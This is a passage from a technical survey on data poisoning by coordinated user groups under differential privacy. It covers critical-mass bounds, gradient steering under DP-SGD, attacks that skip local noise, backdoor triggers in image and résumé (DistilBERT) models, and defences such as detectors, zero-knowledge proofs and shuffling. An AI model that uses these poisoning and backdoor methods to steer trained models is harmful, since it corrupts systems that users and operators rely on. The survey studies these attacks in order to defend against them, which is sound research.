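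The ideal classifier gives every input its most common label in the data. The collective adds a signal to its records, such as a formatting mark, and changes their labels to a target label. It succeeds on a test input if the classifier assigns the target label once someone adds the signal to that input. Let u be the share of honest data that already contains the signal, and Δ the largest lead that another label has over the target label on such data. Then

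success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · u

If a phrase occurs in one in a million honest records and Δ is at its maximum of 1, a collective with α = 0.1% succeeds on at least 99.9% of inputs.

The same formula gives an idea of how much harder it is to change a model's output on a topic that is common in the honest data. Suppose a classifier labels answers as good or bad, 1% of honest records concern nuclear power, and "bad" leads "good" by 20 percentage points on favourable answers. At α = 0.1%, the right-hand side is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In a population of a million, about 10,000 honest records concern nuclear power and the lead is about 2,000 of them, so a thousand members are too few to overturn it. At α = 2%, the theorem guarantees 90% success.

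Members often can't change the label, because someone else assigns it. Then only members whose records already have the target label insert the signal, and the guarantee weakens if that label is rare. Hardt and colleagues tested both versions on 25,000 freelancers' résumés, with a language model that tags each résumé with up to ten IT skills. The collective inserted an unused dash character every 20 words. When it could also change labels, it controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the data. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés in the target class, which was between 1% and 5% of the data, and even then did not reliably control the model's top prediction.

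Training the model for fewer passes reduced the collective's success, as the theory predicts for classifiers that are further from ideal. Hardt and colleagues corrected the exact form of this relationship in August 2024. Privacy noise also leaves a classifier further from ideal, so it should reduce the collective's success too.

For convex models the collective can aim for more than a label. It picks a target model θ*, meaning a complete set of parameters, and tries to make training end there. Training comes to rest where the gradients of all the data cancel. If the honest data have an average gradient of length g₀ at θ*, and the collective can produce data whose average gradient has length g′ in the opposite direction, the critical mass is at most

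α = g₀/(g′ + g₀)

Without clipping, members can make g′ as large as their data allow, so even a tiny collective may be able to steer the model. DP-SGD limits g′ to C, so a thousand users in a million can hold the model only where everyone else's clipped gradients average about C/1,000 or less. A collective of 5% can hold it only where they average C/19 or less. On contested questions, clipping may therefore restrain a small group more than the noise does.

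### Pulling a network towards a chosen target

Neural networks are not convex, so Hardt and colleagues gave the collective more power for this case. It sees the model after every step and can choose new data each time. If the current parameters are θ and the honest data have an average gradient g₀, the collective submits data whose average gradient is

g′ = −((1 − α)/α) · g₀ + ζ(θ − θ*)

The first part cancels the honest data, and the second, with strength ζ, points the update at the target. The average gradient over all the data becomes αζ(θ − θ*), so a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − ηαζ. If ηαζ is 0.001, the distance falls by 63% in 1,000 steps. The collective can reach any target this way, as long as the honest gradients along the route are small enough for it to cancel.

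Solanki and colleagues extended this result to DP-SGD. They define success as the negative of the final distance to the target, so their lower bound on success is the same as an upper limit on the distance. With D₀ for the distance at the start, the limit after T steps is

(1 − ηB)^T · D₀ + (σC/b) · Γ · N

The first term is the pull towards the target. B equals α times the smallest strength ζ that the collective achieves, after clipping, anywhere on the straight line from the start to the target. A larger collective has a larger B, so the remaining distance shrinks faster.

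The second term is the privacy penalty. σC/b is the noise in one coordinate of the averaged gradient, where b is the smallest batch size. Γ equals (1 − (1 − ηB)^T)/B and adds up the noise over the steps, giving older noise less weight because the pull has since corrected part of it. N equals √d + √(2 ln(1/ρ)) and bounds the length of the noise across all d parameters, except with a small probability ρ. The penalty grows in proportion to σ and shrinks as the collective grows. A larger clipping bound C allows a stronger pull but also adds more noise.

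The theorem guarantees success for the collective, so it is weaker evidence that privacy offers protection than it may seem. More noise weakens the guarantee, but that doesn't prove the collective does worse, although Solanki and colleagues did find in experiments that it needs more members. For large networks, the theorem also guarantees no progress. The average of clipped gradients can't be longer than C, so B is at most C/D₀. Substituting this into the formula shows that the limit never falls below the starting distance if σ√d is larger than b. With σ = 1 and batches of 1,000, this happens in any network with more than a million parameters.

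Collectives may still succeed on such networks, because the penalty exaggerates the effect of the noise. It counts noise in all d directions, although only a few may matter for the behaviour the collective wants. It also adds up the noise from different steps as if it always pointed the same way. If the draws are independent, the noise left after long training is only about √(ηB/2) times what the penalty assumes, or 1/45 when ηB is 0.001.

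The assumptions are the larger problem. Solanki and colleagues call their setting the best case for the collective, which has to know the model's state at every step, the honest users' average gradient, and something about the clipping. Clients in federated learning do receive the current model, but users of a chat assistant see only its answers. With α = 0.1%, the collective has to produce a gradient 999 times as long as the honest average just to cancel it, and clipping makes this impossible unless that average is shorter than C/999. Members would then have to find real text with the required gradient, which may not exist.

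Most collectives don't need this much control, because they want a certain behaviour rather than a particular set of ten million parameters. Solanki and colleagues use the ordinary success rate in their experiments, since nobody can identify the right parameters for a large network. For such a goal, members only have to submit consistent examples. The company's training software computes the gradients at every step as the model changes, so the thousand users who reward favourable answers don't need to understand gradients. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) develops theory for collectives with this more realistic level of knowledge, whose members see only their own data and pool it to estimate how likely they are to succeed against a classifier.

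### Private estimators that resist a large corrupted share

The best objection to all this comes from statistics, where some private methods withstand the corruption of a sizeable share of the data because they are private. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, proved this with the same chain of one-record changes that gives group privacy. Suppose a private procedure gives a good result on honest data except with probability β. After k records change, it fails with probability at most

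e^{kε} · (β + kδ)

The factor e^{kε} is enormous for a large group, but β and δ can be small enough to offset it. If both are e^{−2000} and ε = 1, the probability of failure stays below e^{−990} even after a thousand records are changed, so those changes have almost no chance of spoiling the result.

Ordinary failure rates give almost no protection. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) states the bound for δ = 0. If a procedure at ε = 1 fails 1% of the time, the bound guarantees a failure rate under 10% for at most two changed records. For a procedure to resist changes to a fixed share of the data, its failure rate β has to shrink exponentially with the number of records. Running a procedure many times and combining the results is the usual way to make failures rarer, but each run weakens the privacy guarantee.

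Hopkins et al. and Asi et al. independently found a way to build private procedures that have a very small probability of failure. The method starts with a robust estimator that isn't private. For each possible answer, it counts the fewest records that would have to change for the estimator to return that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^{−ε·count/2}. At ε = 1, an answer that requires 100 changes is e^{−50} times as likely as one that requires none, so answers far from the truth almost never come up.

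These results are compatible with the argument from usefulness. A "good" result is one within a certain distance of the truth, and a corrupted share η can still move the estimate by something on the order of η. The resistant estimators prevent a group from having much more influence than a sincere minority of the same size, but they can't reduce its influence below that and remain accurate.

The proofs cover a fairly short list of problems:

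- For one-dimensional quantities, Asi and colleagues show that the best possible error under ε-DP is about the same as the best possible error when an adversary corrupts a share of about ln(n)/(nε) of n records. In d dimensions, the two can differ by a factor of about d.
- Hopkins and colleagues give efficient private and robust algorithms for the mean and covariance of high-dimensional bell curves.
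- Georgiev and Hopkins cover the choice of the best-fitting distribution from a list, and the estimation of means in which only a few coordinates differ from zero.

Many practical private algorithms don't qualify even for these problems. Hopkins and colleagues note that most earlier efficient private estimators fail too often, and Georgiev and Hopkins's comparison shows that privacy does not imply robustness for the two fastest methods for estimating means with few non-zero coordinates. Sometimes the obstacle is computational. For learning parity functions, which test whether the number of chosen bits set to 1 is even or odd, Georgiev and Hopkins prove that efficient private algorithms can't match the failure probabilities of slow ones unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

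Georgiev and Hopkins's general theorem applies to any private procedure, including DP-SGD on a deep network, but deep networks don't meet its conditions. The usual δ is far too large. As with group privacy, it makes the bound useless beyond about twenty records at ε = 1. Nobody has proved that training a large network fails with a probability anywhere near as small as e^{−1000}, and no experiment could measure a probability that small.

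The constructions don't carry over either. The one by Asi and colleagues needs a robust estimator that tolerates a corrupted share of at least about d/(nε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of users. With ten million parameters, a million users and ε = 1, that is ten times the whole dataset. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) also notes that privacy holds for every dataset, while robustness only makes sense under assumptions about how honest data are distributed. Statisticians can assume a bell curve, but there is no comparable model of what people write to a chat assistant.

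Even an extremely reliable network would be protected only against the failures that its definition of a good result rules out. If "good" means 97% accuracy on ordinary inputs, a network with a backdoor can meet that standard every time. If it means balanced answers about nuclear power, someone first has to decide how far the answers can shift before they stop being balanced.

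## When contributors add the privacy noise themselves

Under local differential privacy, each contributor's device adds the noise instead of the company, so a coordinated group can leave it out. The company assumes that everyone added noise, so it gives the group's messages more weight than honest answers would get.

### Undoing the noise in a yes/no survey

Suppose the company again asks its million users whether they like favourable answers about nuclear power, but this time they reply by randomised response, the coin-toss method described earlier. A user whose true answer is yes reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no reports "yes" with probability 1/4. If 300,000 users would truthfully say yes, the collector can expect 225,000 yeses from them and 175,000 from everyone else, or 40% in total. Subtracting 25 percentage points and doubling the result gives the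 true share, 30%.

Because of the doubling, each "yes" adds 1.5 to the estimated number of yeses, and each "no" subtracts 0.5. A person whose true answer is yes adds ¾ × 1.5 − ¼ × 0.5 = 1 on average, and a person whose true answer is no adds 0 on average. But someone who ignores the coins and always sends "yes" adds 1.5.

For other values of ε, a device sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and each "yes" adds e^ε/(e^ε − 1) to the estimate.

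| ε | Chance that an honest device sends the true answer | What one "yes" adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.0003 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 100.5 |

At ε = 0.1, honest answers are barely more informative than coin tosses, so the collector has to magnify the small signal they carry. This also magnifies the messages of people who added no noise. Stronger privacy therefore gives a coordinated group more influence when contributors add the noise themselves, whereas noise that a trainer adds centrally tends to reduce that influence.

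Suppose honest users are evenly split and a thousand coordinated users want to raise the yes count. If they lie about their opinion but let their devices add the noise, they raise the estimated share of yes answers by about 0.05 percentage points, the same as in the central version of this survey. If they skip the noise at ε = 0.1, they raise it by about one point, as much as if 20,000 evenly split sincere users all switched to yes. The honest noise in this survey also has a standard deviation of one point, so the result would not look unusual. Ten thousand coordinated users who skip the noise would shift the estimate by ten points, well beyond the noise.

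### Limits for every local protocol

A better formula for the estimate can't solve this problem. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that the problem affects every local protocol in which each user sends messages to the collector only once.

For a yes/no question, the proof has two steps. First, any private way of randomising a yes/no answer is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing, so an attack on randomised response also works on any other private method. Second, in the attack on randomised response, m users chosen at random all send "yes". The total number of yeses then has nearly the same distribution as in an honest population where the true share is higher by something on the order of m/(εn). No analysis of the messages can reliably tell the two cases apart. This is the argument from usefulness again,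 except that the group now looks like a sincere minority much larger than itself.

The effect grows with the number of possible answers. If users each pick one of d categories and the collector estimates every category's share, m coordinated users among n can skew the estimates by about

m√d/(εn)

where the skew is the sum of the errors over all categories. By lying about their data alone, they could achieve only about m/n. The formula omits constants and a logarithmic factor, so it gives only the scale of the effect.

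With a million users, 100 topics and ε = 1, a thousand coordinated users can skew the estimates by about 0.01, ten times as much as they could by lying about their data. But the noise from honest users, which is roughly d/(ε√n), causes a total error of about 0.1, so a coordinated group would need about 10,000 users, or 1% of the total, to match it. With 100 million users, the noise falls to about 0.01, while a group of 1% can still skew the estimates by 0.1. Collecting more data therefore reduces the noise, but not the skew that a fixed share of users can cause.

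The factor √d arises when the categories are split at random into two halves and the question is which half is more popular. Because each half contains many categories, the differences between their messages largely average out, so a message carries even less information about the half than about the category. Cheu and colleagues show that the effective ε for this question is only about ε/√d. Substituting that value into the yes/no formula gives m√d/(εn).

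The breakdown point is the largest share of corrupted users that any protocol can tolerate while still guaranteeing a meaningful estimate. For estimating the share of users in each of d categories, it is about ε/√d. With 100 categories, that is about 10% of users at ε = 1 and 1% at ε = 0.1. For yes/no questions, and for averaging the gradients that train a model, it is on the order of ε.

These limits apply to the best protocols, and others can allow larger errors. In the simplest extension of randomised response, each contributor sends one noisy bit per category. The group can then cause an error of about md/(εn) in a direction it chooses, and this error is √d times larger than the best protocols allow.

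### Attacks on counts and distributions

Cheu and colleagues studied groups that want to spoil an estimate. At about the same time, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied fake users who want to promote particular items, such as a web page or an app. In one protocol they attacked, each user sends a row of bits, one per item. At ε = 1, the bit for the user's own item is 1 half the time, and every other bit is 1 about 27% of the time. Fake users set the bits for all the promoted items to 1, then set enough other bits to 1 at random to make the row look normal.

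If a share β of all users are fake and promote r items whose true combined share is f, the estimated shares of those items rise by a total of

β(2r − f) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1)

With 5% fake users, ε = 1 and a single target item that 1% of users really have, the gain is 16 percentage points. Fake users who lied about their item but added the required noise would gain only five points. The last term grows as ε shrinks, because the fake messages stay the same while the collector magnifies them more. The attack also worked on a protocol that searches for the most popular items. There, 5% fake users pushed ten randomly chosen items into the top 15 on a synthetic dataset of a million users and on two real datasets, from the San Francisco Fire Department and the US census.

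Later attacks gave finer control. In *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) steered estimated means and variances towards chosen values.

Three of the same researchers then contributed to *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a broader comparison of protocols for numerical data that was presented in 2025. They tried to push whole distributions towards their highest values, using 100,000 synthetic numbers, about 2.2 million New York taxi pick-up times and 178,000 records of San Francisco retirement plans. Attackers made up 1% to 7.5% of users, ε ranged from 0.1 to 4, and each result was averaged over 100 runs.

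They measured how many users who lied about their data but followed the protocol it would take to match the effect of one who skipped the noise. If 5% of users are attackers, this ratio can't exceed 20, because at 20 the estimate already puts every user at the highest value. In tests at ε = 0.2 and 0.6, several protocols reached the maximum ratio on the taxi data once there were enough attackers, so the estimate placed every pick-up in the last 45 minutes of the day.

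A common clean-up step contributed to this result. Noisy estimates often include negative shares, so the collector sets them to zero and adjusts the rest until they sum to one. Taxi pick-ups are spread fairly evenly over the day, and after the attack every time slot except the promoted one could come out negative. Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* that the same step amplified attacks on queries such as "how many users are between 30 and 40?". Their attackers had five to ten times the influence of a normal user.

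Li and colleagues found that when ε was about 1 or more, attackers gained little more by skipping the noise than by lying about their data. However, the experiments used only 32 bins for most protocols, and the theory predicts that skipping the noise gives a larger advantage when there are more bins.

### Attacks on model training

In federated learning, local privacy means the clients add noise to their own model updates. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on three image collections with ten classes each. Two of the 20 clients were malicious and tried to ruin the model. Without an attack, the models misclassified between 5% and 49% of test images, depending on the method, the images and the network. The strongest attacks raised the error to between 86% and 90%, about the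 same as random guessing.

One of the three methods works much like randomised response. Each client reports every parameter as one of two values. At ε = 1, both values lie outside the parameter's normal range, about 2.2 times as far from its centre as the edges are. An honest client chooses between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the true parameter. On the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, the error was 19% without an attack. It rose to 48% when attackers trained their models to be wrong but still chose the reported values at random, and to 87% when they always sent the value that suited their attack. With a larger network at ε = 2.5, the two attacks were about equally effective, with errors of 54% and 52%.

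The other two methods had much weaker privacy, with ε between 13 and 85, and set no limit on the size of an upload. Two attackers among 20 clients who want the average to equal a target model can each send

10 × target − 9 × (their estimate of the honest clients' average)

This raised the error to about 90% even when the attackers added the required noise during their own training. The result is therefore due more to the missing size limit than to local privacy. A thousand clients among a million would have to multiply their target by 1,000, which a size limit would prevent. But the limit has to allow honest updates, which local noise also makes larger.

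Wang and colleagues also tested two ways of combining updates to resist attackers. One keeps the updates closest to one another, and the other discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter. The attackers adapted by staying just inside the accepted range, which was possible because the study let them see every honest client's upload. Under the first defence, the two methods without a size limit reached errors above 60% with 15% malicious clients. The method with two values per parameter resisted the attack until 20% to 25% of clients were malicious on the two simpler image collections, but only until 5% to 10% on the harder one. When the methods without a size limit added enough noise to lower ε to 0.75, attacks by just 5% to 10% of clients were highly effective despite the defences.

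Ruining a model is easier than steering it, and the study did not test triggers or opinions. In principle, the target in the formula could be any model, including one that works normally and favours nuclear power.

### Detecting and cleaning up false messages

Cao and colleagues tried to identify fake users by looking for combinations of items that appeared together too often. When fake users promoted ten items in the protocol with one bit per item, the items' combined estimated share rose by 158 percentage points, which is possible because raw estimates needn't sum to one. Making the estimates sum to one reduced the gain to 46 points, and detecting the fake users reduced it almost to zero. But in a protocol where users send a short code calculated from their item, a gain of 43 points remained even with both defences.

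Li and colleagues' detector simulates honest users based on the collector's estimate, adds the prescribed noise to their data, and checks whether the real messages look similar. It works without information about which items the attackers want to promote. When 5% of users were attackers, it scored above 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It detects that an attack has taken place, but the collector still has to decide what to do with the data.

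No detector of this kind can recognise users who lie about their opinion and then add the noise properly, because their messages look exactly like those of sincere users. At best, such a detector brings a group's influence back down to m/n.

### Restricting what a message can say

Another option is to give attackers fewer messages to choose from. In one protocol, the server assigns each user a random list containing +1 or −1 for every category. Users look up the entry for their category and send it with some noise, so each message is a single bit. Attackers can choose the bit that supports their favourite category, but it also supports about half of the others. If users pick their own lists, attackers can pick one that supports only their favourite. Li and colleagues found that protocols of this type were among the most robust when the server assigned the lists, and among the least robust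 when users picked them.

The main drawback is computing time, which is proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of categories because the server has to process a full list for every user. Restricting messages can also reduce accuracy. In *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), a protocol with few possible messages had a fairly large error from the start, but the error grew very slowly as the share of attackers rose to 10%. The error of a rival protocol with many possible messages grew quickly. The paper's own method started with a small error that grew slowly.

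Even the best one-bit protocol can't beat Cheu and colleagues' limit, because the attackers still choose the bit.

### Proving that the noise is real

Cryptography can take this choice away. In a zero-knowledge proof, a device shows that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, use such proofs in a protocol with three messages:

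1. The device commits to its answer and to some random numbers, in a form that it can't change later and the server can't read.
2. The server sends random numbers of its own.
3. The device calculates its noisy report from both sets of numbers, and sends the report with a proof that the calculation is correct.

The device can't choose favourable noise because it doesn't know the server's numbers when it commits. But it sees the finished report and can refuse to send it. In the nuclear-power survey at ε = 0.1, about 525 of the thousand coordinated users would get a "yes" from the noise, and the other 475 could drop out, which would give the group about half the effect it has without any proof.

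The gain is larger when there are many categories. For three common protocols, Sun and colleagues show that the group's effect falls by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of categories. The protocol that assigns random lists does not improve in this way, since it already limits attackers to about the same level. The proofs add an estimated average of less than half a second per user, based on measurements on server hardware and a model of the network. An earlier system also hid the report from the device, which prevents selective dropout, but it needed more than 20 minutes of computing on each side even for a yes/no question.

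For cases where the company can't change the software on users' devices, Sun and colleagues propose checks that run only on the server, such as capping suspiciously high counts. In their experiments, these checks reduced errors, but by less than proofs did.

Proofs can't establish that an answer is sincere. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) goes further by requiring authenticated data. This takes less than two seconds of computing on the user's device and 5 to 7 milliseconds on the server for its fastest schemes. It suits data that a trusted party can vouch for, but nobody can certify a user's opinion, such as their view of nuclear power.

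### Mixing the messages before analysis

In the shuffle model, a separate server shuffles all the messages before the collector sees them. Since the collector doesn't know who sent what, each device can add less noise for the same overall ε. Cheu and colleagues recommended shuffling partly because it resists manipulation much better than purely local protocols.

Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2025), in *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy*, are less optimistic about ordinary shuffling. Adding less noise to each message weakens the attack, but honest devices still add some and fake users add none, so the collector still magnifies the fake messages, especially when ε is small.

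Their solution is to have the shuffler add the noise. Users encrypt their true answers and send them without noise. The shuffler, which can't read them, randomly discards some, adds encrypted dummy answers and mixes everything. The collector decrypts the result and corrects for the dummies and the discarded answers. Since honest users add no noise either, fake users gain no advantage by skipping it. They can only lie about their answers, so their influence no longer depends on ε. The most accurate version had a squared error 100 to 10,000 times smaller than that of existing shuffle protocols.

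In return, users have to trust that the shuffler adds the right number of dummies and doesn't cooperate with the collector. If the two cooperated, they could read everyone's true answers, whereas in an ordinary shuffle protocol some noise would usually remain. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) also limits attackers to lying, and relies on trusted processors.

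## Experiments on centrally trained models

Researchers use experiments to find out how large a group has to be to steer a private model in practice, since neither the group-privacy bound nor the argument from usefulness shows this. They alter part of a dataset, train models on it with and without differential privacy, and check how often the models do what the altered records were meant to teach.

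### The first attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues tested their theorem in 2019 by attacking two methods much simpler than DP-SGD. Output perturbation trains an ordinary model and then adds noise to its parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the error function before training minimises it. They applied both methods to logistic regression, which sorts records into two classes, and to ridge regression, which predicts a number.

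The most effective version of their attack adjusts records in much the same way as training adjusts parameters:

1. The attacker lets every record in the dataset move, with a penalty for moving far, and selects the k records that move furthest.
2. The attacker draws noise as the trainer would, trains a model, and calculates how the attack's cost would change if each selected record moved a little.
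3. The attacker moves the records in the direction that lowers the cost, keeps them within the range that the trainer accepts, and repeats the last two steps thousands of times.

In one test, a model was trained with strong privacy (ε = 0.1) on 317 points in a plane. A diagonal line separated the two classes, but the attacker wanted the model to use a vertical line instead. The attack was measured by half the squared distance between the model's two parameters and the attacker's target, so lower values meant the attacker was closer to succeeding. When the attacker changed ten points, the value was 3.43, which Ma and colleagues did not consider a significant reduction. Changing all 317 points lowered it to 1.20.

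In another test, a ridge regression model trained at ε = 1 predicted the quality of 1,598 red wines, and the attacker wanted it to give one of the worst a high score. Changing 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, moved the prediction substantially closer to the attacker's target. The same share of the chat company's million users would be 63,000 people. The attack also worked at ε = 0.1 on a model trained on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, where the attacker aimed to have a small cluster of abnormal spines classified as normal.

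None of the attacks reached the theorem's bound, which is a cost of practically zero for 317 changed points at ε = 0.1. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose or that stronger attacks may exist.

Their figures for the points in the plane show how the noise contributes to this gap. Without noise, training on the clean data would give parameters of (1.86, 1.85), and training on the fully altered data would give (2.21, 0.04). The target was (2.6, 0), so the cost would fall from about 2 to about 0.08. Nearly all of the remaining 1.20 therefore comes from the noise, which scatters the models around their average. The attacker moved the average almost to the target but could do little to reduce the scatter. Ma and colleagues also found that, with 100 changed points, the cost fell as they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, which is consistent with less noise causing less scatter.

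The scatter makes an attack's result less predictable for a company that releases a single model, but it doesn't bring the average back to where it was.

### The dispute over DP-SGD as a defence

Hong and colleagues tried DP-SGD as a defence in 2020 for a different reason. According to *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023), they had noticed that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean records and point in different directions. They used DP-SGD to offset both differences. Jagielski and colleagues describe the defence as effective against the attacks known at the time, but Razmi and colleagues describe the results on backdoors as not promising.

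A year later, Jagielski and Oprea argued in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that DP itself is not a defence. They attributed much of private training's success against poisoning to its frequent use of learning methods that are robust even without DP.

Razmi and colleagues tested this question with backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They put a 4 × 4 pixel patch in the corner of half the images of one class and relabeled those images as another class. This altered about 5% of the training data, since each dataset has ten classes. Without differential privacy, the CIFAR-10 model classified 91.2% of normal test images correctly and gave the false label to 98.1% of images with the patch. On MNIST, the figures were 98.9% and 100%.

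With DP-SGD, more noise lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. How quickly each fell depended on the learning rate, the clipping bound and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). Razmi and colleagues think differences in such settings explain why earlier studies disagreed.

At ε = 1, the attack's success rate rose with the share of altered images, but DP-SGD stopped the attack when that share was at most 10% of the class, or about 1% of all the data. Razmi and colleagues then looked for the weakest level of privacy that still kept the success rate of an attack this size at or below 1%. The table compares DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with three other methods.

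| Method | ε | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% |
| ALIBI (noise on the labels only) | 2 | 89.5% |
| LP-2ST (random replacement of labels, in two stages) | 0.9 | 79.9% |
| PATE (voting) without noise | No guarantee | 85.0% |

DP-SGD thus stopped a group of 1% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. ALIBI and LP-2ST protect only the labels, so their ε doesn't mean the same thing as DP-SGD's, but they also weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

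The PATE result supports Jagielski and Oprea's argument. PATE divides the private data among many "teacher" models, here 200, which vote on labels for a separate set of images. A "student" model then learns from those labels. Adding noise to the votes makes the method differentially private. Razmi and colleagues got their best defence by leaving out the noise and using only images on which a large majority of teachers agreed, typically 180 of the 200. When 1% of the data is altered, each teacher's share contains about two triggered images on average, which is usually too few for it to learn the backdoor. The defence therefore comes from splitting the data and requiring agreement, and it works without any privacy guarantee.

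These results may overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker used a standard backdoor and didn't adapt it to private training. On the other hand, Razmi and colleagues left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of images, because it would have weakened the attacks.

### Using poisoning to measure privacy

An attacker who knows about clipping can do better. Jagielski and colleagues designed such an attack in 2020, though their purpose was to measure how private DP-SGD really is. They reversed the argument from group privacy. If k poisoned records raise the probability of some outcome from p to p′, then with δ = 0 the privacy parameter must satisfy

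ε ≥ (1/k) · ln(p′/p)

To estimate the two probabilities, they trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with k poisoned records, then counted how many in each group a test classified as poisoned, based on how the model scored the poisoned record. With an allowance for sampling error, the formula gives a lower bound on the true ε with 99% confidence. With 500 models of each type, this bound can't exceed 4.54, even if the test makes no mistakes.

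Ordinary backdoors performed badly in this audit. On Fashion-MNIST, they gave a measured ε of at most 0.11 when the trainer clipped the gradients but added no noise, even though training without noise has no privacy guarantee. These attacks rely on long gradients, which clipping shortens. Jagielski and colleagues instead found the direction in which the honest data vary least, where even a small change stands out. They created a record of typical length in that direction, gave it the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and inserted one to eight copies.

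With this attack, the measured ε was usually within a factor of about 12 of the proven one. For small neural networks that sort shopping records into 100 customer groups (the Purchase-100 dataset), the proven ε was 4 and the measured ε was 0.46. A common privacy attack, which tries to guess whether a given record was in the training data, gave a measured ε of only 0.04.

The gap may shrink as attacks improve. But even if the true ε were only a tenth of the proven one, the guarantee would not meaningfully limit a large group. For a proven ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a true ε of 0.1 would mean that the group-privacy bound stops ruling anything out at 93 records instead of 13. The audit also counts any detectable difference between models, including a slightly different score on one artificial record, which is far smaller than a change users would notice.

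### Clipping, noise or a less accurate model?

The audit also helps separate the possible reasons DP-SGD resists poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues trained small networks to tell T-shirts from trousers, varying the clipping bound C and the amount of noise. The table gives the measured ε for networks that started from the usual random parameters.

| Proven ε | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
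| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| None (no noise) | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

All these networks reached 96% to 98% training accuracy, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the differences. At C = 0.5, the attack had little visible effect even without noise. At C = 2, noise had a much larger effect, and the measured ε fell from 0.79 without noise to 0.09 at the strongest noise setting.

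Much of clipping's effect depended on the random starting point. When every network started from the same parameters and the trainer added no noise, the test identified the poisoned networks perfectly at all three clipping bounds. A small clipping bound C shortens every step, so the poisoned records move the network only a little, and differences between random starting points can hide that movement.

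For the shopping records, by contrast, most of the protection came from the noise. With the usual random start and no noise, the measured ε was between 1.52 and 4.52, depending on C. With the small amount of noise that gives a proven ε of 16, it was between 0.63 and 0.77. The starting point mattered less because these networks trained for longer and with a higher learning rate.

A loss of accuracy could still explain part of Razmi and colleagues' results, since attack success and model accuracy fell together in their experiments. They also tracked errors during training and found that networks trained without noise learned the triggered images before the normal ones, while networks trained at ε = 1 learned the normal images first. Private training therefore seems to hinder the learning of triggered images in particular, which a general loss of accuracy would not explain.

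### Collectives under DP-SGD

Solanki and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the case of the thousand users, because they varied both the strength of the privacy and the size of the group. They used four datasets:

- For MNIST's handwritten digits, they trained an 18-layer image network from scratch.
- For CIFAR-10's photographs of objects, they first trained the same type of network without privacy on a related public collection, and then privately on CIFAR-10.
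- For Hardt and colleagues' résumé task, they privately fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model.
- For records of a bank's marketing campaign, they trained a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

The collective added a signal to its records and gave all of those records the same label. In the images, the signal was either a patch in the corner or a faint grid over the whole picture, and the label was the digit 8 or "ship". In the résumés, the signal was a small dash every 20 words, as in Hardt and colleagues' experiment. In the bank records, members shifted one value by a fixed amount.

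Solanki and colleagues trained models at ε = 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2.5, 5 and 15, with δ = 10⁻⁵, and without privacy. They ran each combination of ε and group size with three random seeds. They usually set the clipping bound to the median length of the gradients early in ordinary training. They measured success by adding the signal to every test input and counting how often the model predicted the collective's label. A group had to achieve close to 100% success to count as reaching the critical mass.

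On all four datasets, the critical mass rose as ε fell. The same was true for both image signals, for tighter and looser clipping bounds, and for a method that sets the clipping automatically. Solanki and colleagues plot success against collective size but do not list the critical masses, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A large enough collective could still succeed under strong privacy.

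Clipping probably explains part of the rise. If the clipping bound is the median gradient length, about half of the honest records initially contribute gradients as long as any member of the collective can, so a small group can't make up for its size with longer gradients.

The company pays for the extra resistance with lower accuracy, but the price varies. The table gives the accuracies with median clipping.

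| Data | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 100% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 86% | 61% | 57% | 49% | 44% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank records | 82% | 82% | 82% | 83% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't use privacy to prevent significant influence from a collective without making its model uncompetitive. The results on CIFAR-10 support this well, since a model that is right 44% of the time is of little use. But on the digits, accuracy fell by only five points even at ε = 1, and on the bank records it hardly changed. On the résumés, the model earns credit for every label it correctly leaves out, so even a weak model can score well.

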